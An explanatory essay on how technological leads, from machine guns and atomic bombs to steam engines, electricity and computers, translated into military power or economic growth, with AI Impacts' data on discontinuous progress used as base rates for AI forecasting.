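An infantryman with a muzzle-loading musket usually stood up to ram powder and ball down the barrel, and fired two or three shots a minute. The breech-loading rifles that spread in the 1860s took a ready-made cartridge at the rear, so a soldier could reload lying down and fire about twelve times a minute. Spiral grooves in the barrel made his bullets accurate at several hundred metres. In 1884 Hiram Maxim, an American inventor in London, built a machine gun that used the recoil of each shot to throw out the empty cartridge and load the next. It fired about 600 rounds a minute, as many as fifty riflemen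 could.

Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company used the Maxim in 1893 to conquer the Ndebele kingdom, in what is now Zimbabwe. On 25 October about 5,000 Ndebele attacked a company column of 700 men at night near the Shangani river. The column, which had five Maxims, lost four men and killed about 1,500. A week later it repelled some 10,000 attackers, and three days after that it occupied the capital, Bulawayo. The Ndebele had thousands of rifles too, including 1,000 that Rhodes's agents had given their king, Lobengula, for mining rights, but few of his men had learned to shoot well.

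The company's superiority depended on having its machine guns at hand. In December, 37 of its men rode after Lobengula without one. A rising river cut them off from the main column, and about 3,000 Ndebele killed 34 of them.

Omdurman, on the Nile opposite Khartoum, was a far larger battle. In September 1898 General Herbert Kitchener brought 25,800 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers against the Mahdist state, an Islamic government that had ruled most of Sudan since 1885. He had 44 guns and 20 Maxims on land, and another 36 guns and 24 Maxims on his river steamers, according to BritishBattles' *Battle of Omdurman*. The Khalifa, the Mahdist ruler, had around 50,000 men, most armed with swords and spears. Cartwright, in *Battle of Omdurman* (2026), notes that Kitchener insisted on building a railway as he advanced, to keep his army supplied.

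Winston Churchill, who fought at Omdurman as a young cavalry officer, describes the battle in *The River War*. The first attackers got no closer than about 800 yards to the British infantry, who had the latest magazine rifles. They came within 300 yards of Kitchener's Sudanese soldiers, who had an older, single-shot breech-loader. Later the Khalifa sent two large forces against one isolated brigade. They were supposed to attack together but arrived one after the other, so the brigade beat the first before turning to face the second. When help came, the brigade's men had about three cartridges each and the nearest attackers were 100 yards away. Churchill thought that a simultaneous attack would have left the brigade in an almost hopeless position, but that Kitchener would still have won the battle.

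Churchill put the Mahdist dead at more than 9,000, and Cartwright gives at least 11,000. Kitchener's army had about 48 men killed. A good part of its casualties came from one charge, in which fewer than 400 British lancers rode into a hidden mass of about 2,700 men. They fought hand to hand, and in two minutes 70 of the lancers were killed or wounded.

Lanchester's square law gives a rough measure of the edge in such battles. Since aA² − bB² stays constant during a fight, the numbers at the start (A₀ and B₀) and at the end (A₁ and B₁) show how effective each member of force A was compared with each member of force B:

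a/b = (B₀² − B₁²)/(A₀² − A₁²).

The table counts only the dead as losses. The last column reflects everything that helped the better-armed side, including cannon, gunboats and good positions.

| Battle | Better-armed side (dead) | Opponents (dead) | Edge needed for a draw | Edge in the battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shangani, 1893 | 700 (4) | 5,000 (1,500) | 51 | about 2,300 |
| Omdurman, 1898 | 25,800 (48) | 50,000 (9,000) | 4 | about 330 |
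| Isandlwana, 1879 | 1,800 (1,300) | 20,000 (1,000) | 123 | about 13 |

### Isandlwana, Adwa and the Musket Wars

At Isandlwana, in southern Africa, the Zulus destroyed a British camp whose infantry had good breech-loaders, but not yet Maxim guns. The British commander, Lord Chelmsford, had left the camp unfortified and marched away with about half his force to look for the Zulu army. The remaining riflemen stood in a long thin line, and the Zulus went round both ends. That night, some 150 men with the same type of rifle held the nearby mission station of Rorke's Drift against 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus. They fought from behind walls of grain sacks and biscuit boxes and lost 17 men. By the same formula, each defender was worth several hundred attackers.

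The Zulus' victory delayed their defeat by only a few months. Britain, which the Zulus had no way to threaten, sent reinforcements and broke the Zulu army in July 1879.

Ethiopia did better. According to *Imperialism and War Technology*, Europeans were very careful to keep their new weapons from Africans and Asians, but the Ethiopian emperor, Menelik II, found plenty of sellers. Rival European governments wanted his friendship, and Italy itself had supplied some of his rifles. At Adwa on 1 March 1896 he had perhaps 100,000 men, most of them with firearms, against about 17,700 under Italian command. The Italians marched by night in separate columns with bad maps, lost touch with each other and had to fight separately. About 6,000 of their soldiers died, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

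Guns reached the Māori of New Zealand one group at a time, so the Musket Wars of about 1807 to 1840 show unusually clearly what happens as a weapon spreads. The Ngāpuhi lived in the north, around a bay where many European ships called. Their first few muskets did them little good, and in 1807 their enemies ambushed them and killed many while they reloaded. In 1820 the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika visited England, and on the way home he stopped in Sydney and traded most of his presents for several hundred muskets. From 1821 he led long raids against peoples who had almost none, and his men killed or enslaved thousands.

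The survivors were desperate for guns. Traders wanted flax for making rope and might ask a ton of it for one musket, so whole communities moved to unhealthy swamps to prepare it. By the early 1830s most groups had muskets and had added trenches to their fortified villages. Raiding became riskier and gradually stopped, although the spread of Christianity also helped end it. Hongi's people had held a clear advantage for about ten years.

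The wars killed perhaps 20,000 people out of a population of around 100,000. Historians disagree about how many of these deaths to blame on guns. James Belich points out that potatoes, another European import, fed war parties on longer campaigns, and Angela Ballara argues that Māori were mostly fighting over old grievances according to their own customs. Neither point explains why the groups with muskets won so often in the 1820s. The new fortifications later worked against the British too. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 Māori sheltered from a heavy bombardment in trenches and bunkers, then repelled an assault by part of a 1,700-strong British force.

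Japan caught up with the industrial powers. The United States sent steam warships there in 1853 and pressured its government into a treaty the next year. After 1868 new leaders bought foreign ships, hired foreign instructors and introduced conscription and a national land tax. Japan beat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, about fifty years after the Americans first came. The foreign threat alone doesn't explain this success, because China had met steam warships twelve years before Japan did but made little effort to modernise its forces until the 1860s. Headrick adds that Egypt tried to copy Western technology in the early nineteenth century and failed.

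Industrial weapons led to lasting rule where opponents could not catch up in time. Rhodes's company put down a large uprising in 1896–97 with British troops' help and governed until 1923. Britain defeated the Khalifa's last army in November 1899 and controlled Sudan until 1956.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and for the next four years no other country had an atomic bomb. Some people wanted the US government to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

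American leaders got little from the Soviet Union in those years. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more flexible at a conference in London in September 1945, but the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about it and conceded almost nothing. In 1946 the Soviets rejected an American plan for international control. They tightened their hold on eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman sent bombers to Britain during the blockade, though not the type that could carry atomic bombs. An airlift supplied the city with food and coal until the Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949.

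Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946 under American pressure, which the atomic bomb may have strengthened. The bomb may also have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe, though it is unclear whether Stalin ever considered one.

The American atomic monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had the parts for about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about thirty aircraft could carry one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The Soviet Union had just survived a war that killed more than 20 million of its people, and the committee did not think the attack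 would, by itself, make it surrender or stop its army from overrunning western Europe.

Truman also did not want to start such a war. A more ruthless government with several hundred bombs might have extracted much more, so these four years are weak evidence about what a longer monopoly would bring.

The American nuclear monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had passed on details of the design. Spying probably saved the Soviets a year or two, but they also had capable physicists of their own, and everyone had known since Hiroshima that a bomb could work.

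### Why nuclear states are so hard to conquer

When two enemies can each answer a surprise attack with nuclear weapons, neither can conquer the other without suffering unacceptable damage. Political scientists call this change the nuclear revolution. James Fearon explains it in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) and doubts that AI will undo it. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, even while losing on the battlefield. In earlier wars, the winner could usually inflict the most harm on the other side's people only after breaking through their defences.

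Nuclear deterrence requires a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a surprise attack. States protect that ability by putting missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Suppose a country has 100 warheads in separate places, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, and on average five survive. Even with a 99 per cent chance per warhead, the attacker misses at least one about 63 per cent of the time. One surviving warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people, a loss that hardly any conquest would justify.

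North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and thousands fewer warheads, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. He also observes that American superiority has not enabled Washington to stop North Korea's weapons programme. He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. He sees a crisis between nuclear powers as more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid one with a bigger army.

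Nuclear weapons are much less useful for taking something or holding distant territory. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, and Britain took them back with conventional forces. The United States lost in Vietnam with thousands of warheads unused. Trevor Dupuy, in a passage quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*, treated strategic nuclear weapons as the only weapons that had ever altered the balance of power without new tactics to exploit them. Their success in preventing conquest supports him, but it has made borders harder to move, while earlier weapons usually became famous for making conquest easier.

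### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq, which had one of the world's largest armies, invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing in January 1991, using stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs. Carter Malkasian reports in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that six weeks of air attacks destroyed 20 per cent of Iraq's troops, tanks and armoured carriers. The ground campaign then took 100 hours. About 240 coalition soldiers were killed, or one in 3,700, compared with two to five in every hundred in most previous wars. Estimates of the Iraqi dead run from a few thousand to several tens of thousands.

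Many American officials concluded that technology now decided wars, and spoke of a "revolution in military affairs". In a 1996 article, *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued instead that the coalition's losses were so low because its new technology met an opponent who made serious mistakes, and that neither would have been enough alone.

Biddle's main example was the battle of 73 Easting on 26 February 1991, in which American cavalry destroyed much of an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade with very few losses. The American tanks had heat-sensing sights that could find targets through blowing sand. But the Iraqis had also piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which made the tanks easier to spot and did not stop American shells. The Iraqis also had too few lookouts, so the attack surprised them. When analysts re-ran the battle in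 computer simulations without these errors, American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans kept all their equipment. Biddle also pointed out that US Marines with much older tanks had suffered few losses in other battles.

A made-up example shows how the two causes multiply each other's effects. Suppose 100 tanks defend a position, and an attacker with superior sights can destroy every exposed tank before it fires. He takes fire from 50 tanks if the defenders hide 50, but from only five if they carelessly leave 95 exposed. Without the sights, he takes fire from all 100 in both cases, so the defenders' carelessness makes no difference.

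Critics replied that Biddle gave too little weight to the bombing, which had worn down many Iraqi units before they met coalition tanks. The Republican Guards at 73 Easting still had most of their tanks and fired back, which supports Biddle's argument. However, bombing may have caused some of the Iraqis' errors, since exhausted soldiers are less likely to dig deep holes or keep a good lookout. According to The Dupuy Institute, Dupuy credited both air power and the better fighting quality of American troops.

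The coalition freed Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power and crushed the revolts that followed. In late 2001 American air strikes, small special-operations teams and Afghan allies overthrew Afghanistan's Taliban government within about two months. In 2003 a larger American-led invasion removed Saddam in three weeks. Malkasian gives the American casualty rate in that invasion as one in 2,500. Insurgencies followed in both countries. About 4,500 American service members died in Iraq, most of them after Saddam's army had collapsed. In Afghanistan, the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

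Stronger rivals could counter the weapons directly. Russia and China studied the Gulf War and built air defences and long-range missiles in response. By the mid-2010s, Malkasian writes, American officers generally recognised that they could no longer count on such control of the air against either country. The advantage of 1991 therefore lasted about twenty-five years against conventional armies.

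The failures in Iraq and Afghanistan belong to a pattern that began soon after the Second World War. Headrick writes that France, the Soviet Union and the United States all controlled the air over insurgents who beat them on the ground. Part of the reason is that the gap in weapons was narrower on the ground. Most of the Khalifa's men had carried swords and spears, but Iraqi insurgents had automatic rifles, rockets and roadside bombs that could destroy an armoured vehicle. The stronger side's aims had also changed. Kitchener's government intended to keep Sudan, while American leaders wanted to hand power to friendly local governments and leave, which gave the insurgents a reason to wait.

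## How often has a technology jumped far ahead of its trend?

Weight for weight, the first atomic bombs were about 2,400 times as powerful as the best earlier explosive, yet the United States won few concessions with them while no other country had them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has looked for other such jumps in technology. Katja Grace, who led the search, explained why in *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (2015). If AI improves steadily, people can estimate when it will match humans from its rate of progress and how far it has left to go, but such estimates are much less useful if AI is likely to jump.

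### Turning a jump into years

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions for technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trends, partly by offering a reward and partly by searching online for graphs with sudden steps. They then looked for historical data on specific measures, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day. By 2020 they had examined 38 trends.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates how long the earlier rate of progress would have taken to reach each new record. In its example, a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. That gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend.

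If earlier progress was exponential, the calculation uses logarithms. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* starts with gunpowder, which it dates to about 800 and rates at half the power of the same weight of TNT. The best explosive of 1942 had 1.85 times the power of TNT. Over those 1,142 years the yearly growth rate was

ln(1.85/0.5) / 1,142 = 0.001146, or about 0.11 per cent.

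The bomb of 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. At the old rate, explosives would have needed

ln(4,500/1.85) / 0.001146 ≈ 6,800 years

to improve that much. The result depends heavily on how slow progress had been. An explosive merely twice as strong as the best of 1942 would have counted as a jump of about 600 years.

AI Impacts counts jumps that put a technology at least ten years ahead of its earlier trend, and calls those of at least a hundred years "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear and that the new record fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

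### Ten large jumps

According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated in 2020, 20 of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve trends, or 32 per cent, had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of these:

| Date | Event | What improved | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BCE | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Height of the tallest structure | 8,500 |
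| 1858 | *Great Eastern*, a British steamship | Size of the largest ship | 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German cannon | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
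| 1931 | George Washington Bridge, New York | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | Atomic bomb | Explosive power for its weight | 6,800 |
| 1957 | Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Four of the ten jumps involved crossing the Atlantic, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains why an ocean produces jumps. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, so it did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic. When aeroplanes had the range to cross, in 1919, the record reflected sixteen years of gains in speed all at once. The missile is a stronger case because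 a projectile that coasts most of the way must travel at about 7,000 knots to get across, so the first one to succeed was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace thinks anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this.

Nuclear weapons had a threshold too, because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano adds that there are only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Engineers could not fill the gap with a series of slightly better bombs.

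Jumps were most common in features that are useful but not the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind had 4.6 jumps each on average, counting small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and usually find many small ones. The atomic bomb partly supports this. In 2014 dollars, early bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT they could replace, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT itself. But an air force also has to deliver its explosives, and Christiano estimates that by 1950 atomic bombs could kill people for about a tenth of the cost of firebombing, even including development.

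### Jumps and faster growth

Progress often sped up after a jump. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) records that the best explosive went from 4,500 times the power of TNT in 1945 to 5 million times by 1960. But fast growth can also stop. The Egyptians built a pyramid more than twice as tall as Djoser's within about a century of his, and after that nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

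Grace calls the link with growth a quick observation that needs checking, and the method produces part of that link. The researchers usually kept using the old growth rate until two records in a row had beaten it. If progress speeds up from 1 unit a year to 10 and the next record comes five years later, the old rate would have taken 50 years to reach that record. It therefore counts as a 45-year jump, even though progress was steady over those five years.

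Later work by AI Impacts on major inventions also found that progress usually speeds up after the first version, which tends to be nearly useless. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first plane to fly across non-stop crash-landed in Ireland. A poor first version warns rivals before its owner has gained much from it. The atomic bomb was an exception because the wartime American programme that built it, the Manhattan Project, needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret. AI Impacts puts the odds at about even that at least one of the general patterns in its analysis is mostly wrong, and most of the examples come from the search for jumps.

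### How far can the count be trusted?

The 32 per cent figure is too high for technologies in general, because people had suggested many of these cases for looking like jumps. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere sought a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, including candle-making, condoms and radar. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had jumped at some point and 13 might have. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, or 24 per cent of the sample, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for large, robust jumps. That leaves 4 in 50, which he rounds to 10 per cent.

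A third is a reasonable guess. AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had made big jumps, and found large, robust jumps in three of them. But Sempere's ratings are quick personal judgements. He lists the transistor as a possible big jump because of the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible, although the cost of computing fell about as fast before the MOSFET was invented in 1959 as it did afterwards.

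The early data are also weak. The trend before Djoser's pyramid depends mainly on two structures, one 5 metres high from about 10,000 BCE and one 13 metres high from about 4000 BCE. Grace notes that the second may have been only the base of a temple, which would have roughly doubled the height. Counting the temple reduces the jump from about 8,500 years to about 1,800. The jump is very large either way, but its exact size is unreliable.

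The choice of measure can matter even more. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead for the tallest still standing. The *Great Eastern*'s 400-year lead shrinks to 11 to 13 years if the earlier trend was already accelerating, as the growth of British warships suggests. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

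Some jumps came from spending more, with little new knowledge. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, believed a ship that large was worth building. It lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The Manhattan Project combined new physics with spending of about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The source of a jump affects how long the lead lasts, because a rich rival can match a larger budget more easily than it can work out a method it doesn't know.

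### Weapons from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in single measures, while *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) studied how whole collections of military technology grew over almost 10,000 years. The study used the Seshat database to follow 373 past societies in 35 parts of the world. For each century, the researchers recorded whether a society used each of 46 technologies, covering metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications, and combined the answers into one score.

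One of the theories they tested holds that more people produce more inventors, who can all build on existing technology:

dT/dt = kNT,

where T is the level of technology, N is world population and k is a constant. To compare this with other explanations, they estimated each region's score, M, from conditions a century earlier:

M(t) = a + b₁M(t−1) + b₂M(t−1)² + g₁X₁(t−1) + g₂X₂(t−1) + … + error.

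Each X is a possible cause, and each g measures that cause's effect. The past score was by far the best predictor, because societies mostly kept the weapons they had. Iron-working and cavalry together had the largest additional effect (0.047 on a common scale), followed by world population (0.039), high scores among societies with related languages (0.037), closeness to the Silk Routes across Asia (0.027) and farm yields (0.020). These effects are small per century but add up. The result for iron and cavalry held even with metals and animals left out of the score.

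A state's population, territory and administration had no detectable effect. Arabia, for example, had only small states when it adopted much of the Eurasian set of weapons around 300 CE, as trade drew it closer to Rome and Persia. It became the centre of an empire only a few centuries later. Contact with other societies therefore seems to have mattered more than size for getting new weapons. Size could still have helped a state buy more of each weapon, but the score would miss this because it counts only kinds of weapon.

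The study is weaker evidence about causes. World population is the same for every region in a given century, so it cannot explain why one region was ahead of another. Many other things also grew over the same period. The data do not separate invention from copying, and century-long steps are too coarse to show short monopolies, such as the Ngāpuhi's ten years with muskets.

### Did the largest jumps shift the most power?

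Of the ten large, robust jumps, only the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile greatly changed relations between states. Together they made nuclear powers harder to conquer. The Paris Gun could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city, and Germany lost the First World War in the year it first used the gun. Djoser could build his pyramid only because he already commanded a great deal of labour.

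Some technologies that shifted power hardly appear in the count of jumps. AI Impacts found that the breech-loading rifles of the colonial wars brought no jump in firing rate, because other guns already fired about as fast. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was 1,465 years ahead of the trend in Atlantic crossing speeds, but the jump is not robust because the trend was based on only two earlier voyages, a Norse one and his own first. A critic of Sempere's survey suggested that even steady progress in large ships would have looked like a jump to the Aztecs.

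Christiano thinks that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was a decisive strategic advantage, and that a lead in any other technology would have had to be much longer. One reader replied that four extra years of progress in fighter aircraft, tanks or code-breaking would also have changed the outcome of the Second World War. That is plausible for a period when all three were improving quickly, and it would mean that a side can gain a decisive advantage without any technology jumping ahead of its trend.

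For AI, these studies offer only a rough base rate for technical jumps. Sempere's figures imply that a technology has about a 0.1 per cent chance per year of making a large, robust jump, or about 1 per cent over ten years. AI Impacts' annual estimate is similar. Sempere's adjusted figures for AI imply about 5 per cent over ten years, but he admits he had no principled way of choosing them. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years' progress in image recognition up to 2012 or in chess programs up to 2018, but the data for both end before today's language models.

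A ten-year threshold is also a poor fit for a field that moves as fast as AI. Another reader of Sempere's survey imagined a secret project spending $1 trillion when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. The computing used in leading AI systems was growing so quickly that the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts would not have counted that as a jump, even though the project would have spent about 10,000 times as much as its largest rival.

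## How long do general-purpose technologies take to transform an economy?

Steam engines, electric motors and computers took decades to transform economies, but they changed them far more than most of the record-breaking ships and towers in AI Impacts' count of jumps. All three are general-purpose technologies, an idea that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in a 1995 article. Such a technology spreads widely, improves steadily, and makes research more productive in the industries that use it. Electric motors, for example, saved factory owners some coal and also let engineers design better factories.

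This effect on research helps explain the delay. Suppose a chipmaker could develop a faster chip for $10 million. The chipmaker would earn $6 million from it, and the firms that build the chip into their own products would earn another $8 million. The chip is worth more than it costs, but the chipmaker would lose $4 million, so it doesn't go ahead. The other firms have the same problem, because their new products would increase chip sales and part of that gain would go to the chipmaker. Both sides therefore invest too little. They can't easily solve this by contract, because nobody has yet thought of many of the uses. A large early customer can help, as the American armed forces did when they bought early chips for missiles.

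Helpman and Trajtenberg turned this idea into a model of growth in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*. In their model, each new general-purpose technology first draws people and money into developing the complementary inputs it needs. Output grows slowly or even falls until enough of these inputs exist, and then growth takes off.

### Growth accounting and the steam engine

Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much a technology has contributed. They multiply the growth of capital (machines and buildings) and of labour by the share of national income that each one earns. Whatever growth is left over is growth in total factor productivity, the amount that people produce from the same capital and labour. For nineteenth-century Britain the usual equation is

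output growth = 0.4 × capital growth + 0.6 × labour growth + productivity growth.

Between 1831 and 1873, British output grew by 2.4 per cent a year. Capital grew by 2.25 per cent, which accounts for 0.9 percentage points of output growth, and labour grew by 1.25 per cent, which accounts for 0.75. The remaining 0.75 points are attributed to productivity, but they include any errors in the data as well as the effects of new inventions and better organisation.

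*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) applied the method to steam alone. Between 1850 and 1870, stationary steam engines earned their owners about 1.2 per cent of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year. The extra engines therefore added 0.012 × 5.2, or about 0.06 percentage points, to the yearly growth of output per worker. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06 points and railways added 0.26. The total of 0.38 points was the most that steam ever contributed. Between 1760 and 1800, when James Watt patented and sold his engine, steam added 0.01 points to yearly growth.

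Watt's engine used less than half as much coal as earlier ones, but waterwheels were still cheaper for most users. Steam didn't catch up with water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, six decades after Watt's patent. A horsepower of steam cost a typical cotton mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870, after engineers learned to build boilers that could safely hold high-pressure steam. Even then, nearly half of all steam power was in mines and cotton mills.

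Crafts leaves out improvements that steam made possible in other industries. He thinks these were negligible before 1850, because inventors had designed the main textile machines for other kinds of power, and that they were probably larger afterwards. Counting them would increase steam's contribution but would not make it come any earlier.

Watt's patent expired in 1800, about half a century before steam had its largest effect on British growth. A monopoly on a general-purpose technology can therefore end long before the economy changes much. Armed forces may benefit sooner. A navy could gain a great deal from a few good steamers, and the British steamer *Nemesis* was fighting its way up Chinese rivers in 1841, when steam was adding only about 0.2 percentage points a year to British growth.

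### Electric motors and the factory floor

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1881. Around 1900, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023). Factories were also slow to change. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) puts electricity's share of the power driving American factory machinery at about 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904. By 1929 it had reached about 78 per cent, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983).

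In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The walls had to be strong enough to hold up the shafts, and the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. Others gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. These changes saved some energy, but the work stayed much the same.

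The large gains came when factory owners put a separate electric motor on each machine, an arrangement called unit drive. They could then build light, single-storey factories, place machines in the order of the work so that materials no longer travelled back and forth, and rearrange one department without stopping the rest. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year.

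Many factory owners waited to switch to electricity because their steam-powered buildings still worked and it didn't pay to tear them down. Electricity was also expensive. Its real price fell by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 10 per cent a year between 1912 and 1920. Owners who wanted a new factory also needed architects and engineers who had designed one before, and who had to learn separately what worked in each industry.

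### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American output per hour had grown by about 3 per cent a year between 1950 and 1972. Growth slowed to about 1.3 per cent a year from 1972 to 1988, and to 0.8 per cent from 1988 to 1996, while firms were buying computers in large numbers.

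Crafts (2001) argues in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* that people had expected too much too soon. The table shows his estimates for electricity and computers, and his later estimates for steam.

| Technology | Period | Points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
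| Electricity, United States | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computers and telecommunications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| Computers and telecommunications, United States | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| Computers and telecommunications, United States | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

American statisticians adjust computer prices for rising quality, which raises the figures for computers, but nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds slightly less than 0.2 points a year. Without it, computers before 1995 did about as well as electricity in its first decades and still far better than steam.

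If computers were still a small part of the economy, they could not have raised growth by much, but that does not explain why growth fell. David thinks the change of system itself reduced growth. Firms bought general-purpose personal computers, then often used them as screens for an older central computer. Staff spent time learning programs that kept changing, and few firms reorganised work around the new machines. He compares this to the years when factories had electric motors but kept their old drive shafts.

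Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, add that statisticians miss some of what firms produce during such a change. Suppose 100 workers make 100 pumps a year, and their employer moves ten of them to work out how to use new software. The firm now makes 90 pumps, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. But the ten have also produced a better way of working, which statisticians don't count. Later all 100 workers go back to making pumps and make 115 a year. Measured productivity then rises too fast, because statisticians also leave out the earlier work's contribution to the gain. On a graph, the error dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

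Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the size of this hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a firm with $1 million of computers at much more than similar firms without them, part of the difference probably reflects training and new methods. Using this method, they calculate that American productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017.

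The method may overstate the hidden investment, because share prices also rise when a firm gains monopoly power or investors become too optimistic. The J-curve accounts well for what happens inside a firm, but it explains little of the slowdown in American productivity after 2004. The gap between the two measures grew by only about 0.3 per cent a year after that date, while annual growth in output per hour fell by more than one percentage point.

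### Does the category explain growth?

Some economic historians doubt that general-purpose technologies explain much growth. Alexander Field questioned in a 2008 paper whether economic history needed the concept. In other work he estimated that American total factor productivity grew by about 2.3 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941, slightly faster than in the 1920s. He credited this growth to progress in many separate industries and to new roads that made trucking cheaper. His estimate weakens the case for treating the 1920s as the one period of exceptional gains from electricity.

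The economist Richard Langlois also doubts the usual account of the 1920s. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), he notes that productivity grew in many sectors at once and credits America's "institutional tolerance for creative destruction", its willingness to let new firms and methods ruin old ones. David and Wright draw the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. They take this as a sign of a common cause, and electricity was available to all of these industries.

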